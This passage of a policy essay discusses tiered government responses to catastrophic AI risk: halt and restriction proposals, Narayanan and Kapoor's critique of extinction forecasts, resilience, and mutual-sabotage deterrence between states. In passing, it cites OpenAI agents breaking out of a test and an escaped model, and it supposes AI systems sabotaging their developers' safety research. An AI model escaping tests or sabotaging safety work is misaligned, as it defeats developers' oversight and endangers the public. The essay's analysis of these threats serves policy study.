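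This fills a gap in the company frameworks, whose thresholds mostly describe a model's capabilities before anything has gone wrong. Responding to an escaped model requires different measures, such as shutting down the data centres it runs on, and help from companies that did not build it. A cloud provider that first learns of its role during the emergency may lose hours deciding whether a request is lawful.

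China already manages emergencies of all kinds in four phases: prevention, warning, response and recovery. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) says that the authorities are extending this system to AI but have not yet worked out the details of the first two phases. It proposes using policies like those of the Western companies for these phases. Models would be tested for dangerous capabilities before release, and each result would trigger safeguards chosen beforehand.

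A practical advantage of the proposal is that Chinese officials would be adding AI to procedures they already use for floods and industrial accidents. The proposal could also make international talks easier if American and Chinese developers ran similar tests. But it would keep the weaknesses of the original policies, including thresholds that are hard to measure and safeguards that companies choose for themselves. A government could fix the second weakness by setting the safeguards itself.

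### Proposals for the top level

No government has a working plan for a halt, but two research groups have proposed ways to hold back the most advanced AI for years.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, in *AI 2040*, aims to postpone superintelligence until 2040. The group's proposals for the United States would let development continue under outside risk assessment and government caps, such as a limit of 1% existential risk per company per month. This is closer to a long period at "restrict" than to a complete stop. Assessors would have to distinguish a monthly risk of 0.5% from one of 2%, which would be hard because experts' estimates of the total risk differ by much more than that. A delay of more than a decade would also fail if a rival country kept developing AI, so American caps would not be enough on their own.

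The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, wants a stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its main provisions are:

- a ban on training runs above 10^24 operations, with monitoring of somewhat smaller ones
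- registration and inspection of all but the smallest clusters of AI chips
- a ban on research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement impossible to verify
- penalties for violations, with force as a last resort

People could keep using existing AI systems. The agreement would last until development could proceed without the risk of catastrophe.

The ban on research is the most intrusive provision, but without it the limit on computing power would soon become ineffective. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a training run at the legal limit would, after about 4.2 years, match a run today with a hundred times as much computing power (3^4.2 ≈ 100). If they became ten times as efficient every year, it would take two years. MIRI acknowledges that new methods could undermine the agreement and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

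Compliance would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can find large data centres by their buildings and power supply, but it is much harder to tell whether a few mathematicians are working on a forbidden algorithm. Governments would need whistleblowers and surveillance of researchers, both of which they could abuse. A threat of force might deter cheating, but it could also turn a disputed inspection into a war between nuclear powers.

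Amodei has different objections. He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. An agreement that bound China as firmly as the United States would address the first objection, so it matters a great deal whether inspectors could make such an agreement work. It would not address the other two, and MIRI's researchers reject the claim about safety.

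The conditions for ending the ban are also poorly defined. Companies and patients would want to know what evidence would be enough, and "when development is safe" gives them no date or test. Without an agreed test, the side that expected to win a renewed race would have a strong incentive to declare the danger over.

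## The objection that tiered frameworks rest on contested forecasts

Some critics think better thresholds can't fix a tiered framework, because the concern behind its upper tiers rests on probabilities that nobody can justify. Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the best-known version of this argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They object to governments acting on forecasts of human extinction, but not to people making such forecasts as an academic exercise or companies using them privately.

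### Where a probability could come from

A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by pointing to a *reference class*, a group of similar past cases. A car insurer, for example, knows how often similar drivers have crashed. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but for car insurance the choice might shift the estimate by only 20% or so. For extinction caused by AI, people have suggested the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these cases whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

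A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use them to work out how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests helps them calculate how much dust would ruin world agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI. Some researchers have estimated when AI might match people by comparing computers with the brain, but these estimates rest on shakier assumptions and don't address loss of control.

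The forecasts therefore rest on personal judgement. In the 2022 tournament, the estimates of a fairly worried AI expert and a fairly relaxed superforecaster differed at least a hundredfold, even after months of trying to persuade each other. Their written explanations were mostly speculation. For example, they suggested that AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster, accidentally killing everyone.

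Defenders of forecasting reply that people can usefully forecast many important events that lack a clear reference class. In mid-December 2021, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. By 11 February 2022 they had raised it to 70%, and Russia invaded 13 days later. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can give probabilities to unique events, but they rightly think that extinction by AI is much less like anything on record than an invasion is. This reply therefore supports forecasting in general, but not any particular probability of extinction.

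Defenders also say, correctly, that numbers are clearer than words such as "unlikely", but people misread numbers too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her estimate of a 15% chance of doom as techno-optimistic, which baffled experts.

A better reply is that stating a probability helps people work out what would change their minds. Suppose one official puts the risk at one in a million and another at 10%. If asked how their estimates would change after an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the power grid for a day, the first might say theirs would rise a thousandfold, while the second, who already expected something like it, would say theirs would barely change. Such answers help in choosing triggers, even if both starting figures are guesses.

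The evidence of 2026 has partly weakened the objection about theory. Economists can now write down the condition for self-sustaining acceleration and put rough numbers into it, so estimates of the chance of a transition no longer rest on intuition alone. No comparable model exists yet for the chance that a transition ends in catastrophe. The break-in by OpenAI's agents is relevant evidence because it showed that AI systems can escape a test, but nobody knows how to derive a probability of extinction from one such incident.

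### The hundred million forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to challenge the idea that governments could rely on the forecasters with the best records, even if those forecasters can't explain their numbers. Two imaginary forecasters, F and G, know the true probability of every event they are asked about, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. F always reports the true probability. G does too, but reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand.

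Being 95% sure that F gets the better score takes about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. With the Brier score, which is based on squared errors, it takes about a trillion.

The first of these numbers comes about roughly as follows:

1. F and G differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, which make up 1% of the total.
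2. Saying 1% instead of 0.5% costs G very little on such an event. Averaged over all events, F's lead is about 0.000025 points per forecast.
3. Luck moves each forecaster's score by about 0.3 points per event. Its effect on the average shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts, and

0.3 ÷ √100,000,000 = 0.00003,

which is about the size of F's lead.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect such a habit from experience, which is too strong because F and G forecast different events in their example. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough to detect it. If the test used only rare events, roughly a thousand would be enough. Someone who gives 1% to one-in-a-million events could be detected even sooner. After 300 such forecasts, probably none of the events would have happened, and the chance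 of that would be only 5% if 1% were right.

So a well-designed test could identify people who exaggerate small risks in general, though not those who judge the risks of lightning strikes and plane crashes accurately but exaggerate the danger from AI. And if a forecast of extinction came true, no one would be alive to score it. The conclusion therefore still holds for extinction, though the famous number does little to support it.

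Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who fear AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting. The logarithmic score imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to something that happens, so an unsure forecaster can expect a better score by giving a higher estimate. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 10%, 0.1% or 0.001%. The middle value is 0.1%, but the mean, about 3.4%, gives the best expected score.

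The point about who becomes a forecaster is good, but the point about scoring is weaker, because a government that compares average costs and benefits needs the mean. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons why the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom. The tournament's forecasters are now known to have badly underestimated AI progress, which is at least one such reason.

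### What a government owes people who disagree

An argument about legitimacy underlies the statistical one. Narayanan and Kapoor say that in a liberal democracy, the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that stops companies from publishing their models must be able to tell the people who lose out why the sacrifice was necessary, and a forecaster's estimate of 3% is a weak reason.

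A reader's comment under the essay objects that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction, but if nobody can estimate that risk, it is unclear how they know this. With the illustrative costs used earlier, a government that refuses to impose restrictions acts as if the chance of catastrophe were below 7%, even if no official has estimated it.

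This reply shows that a government can't avoid judging the probability by doing nothing, but not that it should restrict anything. Narayanan and Kapoor could drop their claim about increased risk and still say that freedom is the right default when the evidence is inconclusive. That default is sensible when people can correct a mistake later, but much less convincing when the mistake would kill them. People exposed to a company's experiment can also ask whether anyone has justified it to them.

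A harder objection to answer is that the chance of a catastrophe depends on what people do to prevent it. The break-even rule starts from the risk if nobody acts. That baseline is clear for an asteroid but not for AI, because companies have to make their systems controllable in order to sell them, so some safety work would happen anyway. A government can instead take present laws and company practice as the baseline and ask what a new measure would add. But forecasters rarely say which baseline they assume, so officials can't simply copy a published figure into the formula.

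Legitimacy also matters in practice. In 2024, a California AI safety bill united its opponents. In Narayanan and Kapoor's experience, many of them felt that the state was overstepping its authority for reasons they found unconvincing. The bill never became law. A year later, California passed SB 53, which mainly requires companies to publish and report information. Two bills are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that a government needs a more widely shared justification for higher-tier measures.

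### Forecasting milestones

Narayanan and Kapoor do see a role for forecasts of milestones, such as AI's performance on a benchmark or its effect on jobs. These milestones occur often enough for us to learn who predicts them well, and preparing for economic disruption requires less justification than stopping a technology.

Defining a meaningful milestone is difficult. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that estimate because the question defined "intelligence" by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They thought passing such exams revealed very little about AI's effects, and preferred measures such as how people do their jobs with and without AI.

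This distinction helps tiered frameworks because most of their triggers are milestones. Officials only have to notice when a milestone happens, not forecast it.

### Resilience instead of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor set out what they would do instead. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the label is less dismissive than it sounds. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, because businesses have to build products around it and reorganise their work.

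"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions on a huge scale, a "speculative" risk. The term means that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question, as further observations settled whether asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth. The comparison is a good argument for research, but it doesn't justify ignoring the risk in the meantime. Astronomers issued a formal warning about the asteroid while its risk was still speculative.

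Their main recommendation is *resilience*, which means acting now so that a shock does less damage later. They sort the measures into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building capacity through research funding, transparency rules and technical expertise in government
- early-warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and defences against known dangers
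- spreading AI widely, for example through open models and more competition

They expect the first three groups to help whatever happens with AI. They acknowledge that the fourth could make a superintelligent system harder to control, but still cautiously recommend it, provided that governments become more prepared to "change course if the trajectory of AI changes".

That condition brings back much of what they wanted to avoid. Somebody has to decide what counts as a change of trajectory, which requires an indicator and a trigger. A government that encourages publishing model weights now is also betting that the danger is small, because publication can't be undone. Resilience still depends on forecasts, though less than restriction does.

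Narayanan and Kapoor oppose limiting who can have powerful AI, partly because such limits would create single points of failure. When nearly everyone used Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, one worm could infect computers everywhere, and they expect the same problem if most applications depend on a few models. This objection applies to licences that leave the market to three companies, but hardly to a cap on how fast those companies may advance, since a cap would tend to let others catch up.

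Their optimism also depends partly on organisations adopting technology slowly. A robot that stole paperclips after being told to fetch some quickly would fail long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. But OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test, before any customer had adopted them. Slow adoption protects people from systems that need approval before they are used, whereas an intelligence explosion inside a company wouldn't require that approval.

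The AI Futures Project replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that within two to ten years AI will start improving itself and become capable enough to make such arguments irrelevant. That forecast is also contested, so it can't settle the matter for anyone who doubts it.

### The missing quadrant

The position has moved since then. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and want to measure how close AI is to automating its own research. They chart opinions about AI by how seriously people take its power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects. AI company leaders who expect a century of progress in a few years score high on the first and low on the second. People who mainly want to protect existing professions and rules score the opposite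 way. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan found too little work that takes both the power and the obstacles seriously, and started a research organisation to do it.

For example, some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases soon, and others answer that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the trials and ask how regulators could speed up testing without making it less safe.

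They think most tests of automated research are misleading because the tasks have answers that are easy to check, and AI has improved fastest on such tasks. In their own first tests, frontier AI agents did open-ended research and wrote papers about it, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected.

This result is compatible with METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled, since that estimate covers only well-specified tasks. It is good evidence against full automation in 2026, but weaker evidence against a strong feedback loop, because AI can speed up research a lot while people still choose the questions. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist and Khan see empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. They are less sure how much it will accelerate capabilities or endanger people, but favour some preparation anyway.

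People who expect an intelligence explosion and people who doubt it now disagree less about what to watch. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly with better models. If reviewers began to accept the agents' papers, both camps would have to treat that as important news, which makes it a promising trigger.

### Which levels need a forecast

The objection is much stronger against some levels than others. The table assumes that officials have already observed a trigger and are certain that a transition is under way. It shows how likely a catastrophe would then have to be for each level's benefits to cover its costs, using the same illustrative costs as before. The last column uses three criteria that Narayanan and Kapoor propose in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) for identifying an "extraordinary" intervention: it acts on anticipated harm,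 it burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses normal lawmaking.

| Level | Chance of catastrophe needed | Marks of an extraordinary intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | 0.005% | None |
| Prepare | 0.1% | None, apart from any standing power to order a halt |
| Restrict | 7% | Acts on anticipated harm |
| Halt | 17% | Acts on anticipated harm, and may bypass lawmaking if a leader orders it by decree |

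The "watch" level needs almost no forecasting. The resilience measures that Narayanan and Kapoor favour already cover much of it and a good part of "prepare". The main things they leave out are tools for verifying a halt and the legal power to order one.

At the "restrict" tier, officials can measure whether the pace of AI progress has tripled, but they must still forecast whether it will end badly. Somebody who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% even during a transition would reject restrictions whether progress had sped up threefold or thirtyfold. Londoners can agree on flood thresholds without agreeing on how fast the sea will rise, because they all know what happens when water comes over the wall. People who disagree about AI have no such shared knowledge of what a transition would do.

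So choosing the thresholds still depends on forecasts, though in a more manageable way. A legislature can openly debate, vote on and change a proposed trigger, which it cannot do when an official acts on a private estimate. Triggers based on dangerous behaviour also depend less on forecasts than triggers based on speed. If AI systems have repeatedly sabotaged their developers' safety research, a sceptic can recognise the problem with much less speculation about the future.

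The objection is strongest against triggers stated as a risk, such as the proposed cap of 1% existential risk per company per month. Before the first nuclear test, some physicists feared that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) reports that the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance at three in a million, and that calculations put the chance below that. The cap for AI is over 3,000 times looser, but the bigger difference is that Compton's colleagues could calculate the risk, while there is no comparable calculation for AI.

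Narayanan and Kapoor count the burden on innocent parties heavily against restrictions. They mostly discuss misuse, where a limit on AI companies punishes toolmakers for what criminals do. The table omits this burden because a company that loses control of its own research systems is itself responsible. This makes a cap on automated research easier to justify than a ban on open models.

### Whether the ladder itself is dangerous

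Even a framework with well-chosen thresholds might do harm. Writing down a series of emergency steps could make the highest ones seem normal, give governments powers they never give up, or alarm rival countries.

Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about the growth of government power. They point out that open models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones, so a government trying to keep dangerous capabilities scarce would have to control more and more of what people may build and publish. It would then have to do the same for the next technology. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making information on the internet. The US government also restricted encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing it. Courts and later administrations reversed the encryption rules, and encryption became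 the basis of online banking.

Narayanan and Kapoor challenge supporters of extraordinary measures to say where they would stop. A tiered framework makes that question easier to answer than an improvised response does, because it can list in advance what each level forbids and when the powers expire. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that governments that neglect resilience may be forced into drastic action. That is a reason to fear an unprepared government more than one with a written plan. But they admit that resilience needs many agencies to cooperate, which the US government does badly, and a government that can't manage resilience may not manage a tiered framework either.

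A proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues clearly illustrates the worry about normalisation. Under their ladder for countries, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each superpower deters the others from seeking dominance through superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the attempt. The steps run from spying to secretly spoiling a rival's training runs, then to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities. The main trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves.

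They claim that this situation already exists by default and that clear steps would make it safer. They dismiss a voluntary halt because armed forces want the capabilities, such as hacking, that are meant to trigger it, and because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. This seriously challenges the "halt" level of any framework without a means of verification.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) expect countries to become more accepting of sabotage as they understand the danger, and note that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. So the ladder's supporters agree that it would make drastic steps more normal, and regard this as an advantage. Domestic scales don't always have this effect, and the American terrorism alerts instead made it normal to stay at yellow.

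Deterrence also depends on knowing what the other side is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM assumes. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where an attack unmistakably crosses a line. The RAND analyst Michael Mazarr doubts that either superpower could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he fears a "hair-trigger" standoff in which both sides keep searching for signs that the critical moment has come.

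Suppose that two countries each assess the other every quarter, and that each assessment has an independent 2% chance of wrongly finding that a recursion has begun. Over five years they make 40 assessments, and the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.98^40 ≈ 55%.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race to superintelligence causes these dangers and that MAIM reduces them, since the lower steps let countries signal alarm without going to war. They add that a red line can work without being exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that line is. This is a fair answer to the worry about vagueness, but it is less reassuring about mistakes, because an AI improving itself inside a data centre is harder to notice than a power cut.

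The gentler steps might also disappear. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, missiles would be the only remaining threat. This puts the two kinds of ladder in conflict. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic promise stronger security as their models approach the thresholds for automated research, while Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a country that hardens its data centres against attack may appear to be preparing a bid for dominance. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) judges a world of mutual sabotage likely to be safer than an international arms race, though somebody could still build misaligned AI in it.

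Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects and invest in resilience instead. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly want to make the AI industry harder to disrupt. These plans seem less likely to start a war by accident. But Mazarr's plan also depends on a forecast that superintelligence will arrive unevenly and through many small steps. He accepts that a single sudden threshold could change how governments behave.

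A government's alarm could also provoke a rival. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that a nuclear power would normally attack another over AI, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack would be especially likely if one side's leading AI systems were *evidently* going through an intelligence explosion. A public announcement that the United States had moved to "restrict" would be close to such evidence. The announcement would be much less frightening if the same trigger automatically slowed the company's work and opened it to foreign inspectors. If the trigger instead brought the company more chips and military protection, Chinese leaders would have good reason to assume the worst.
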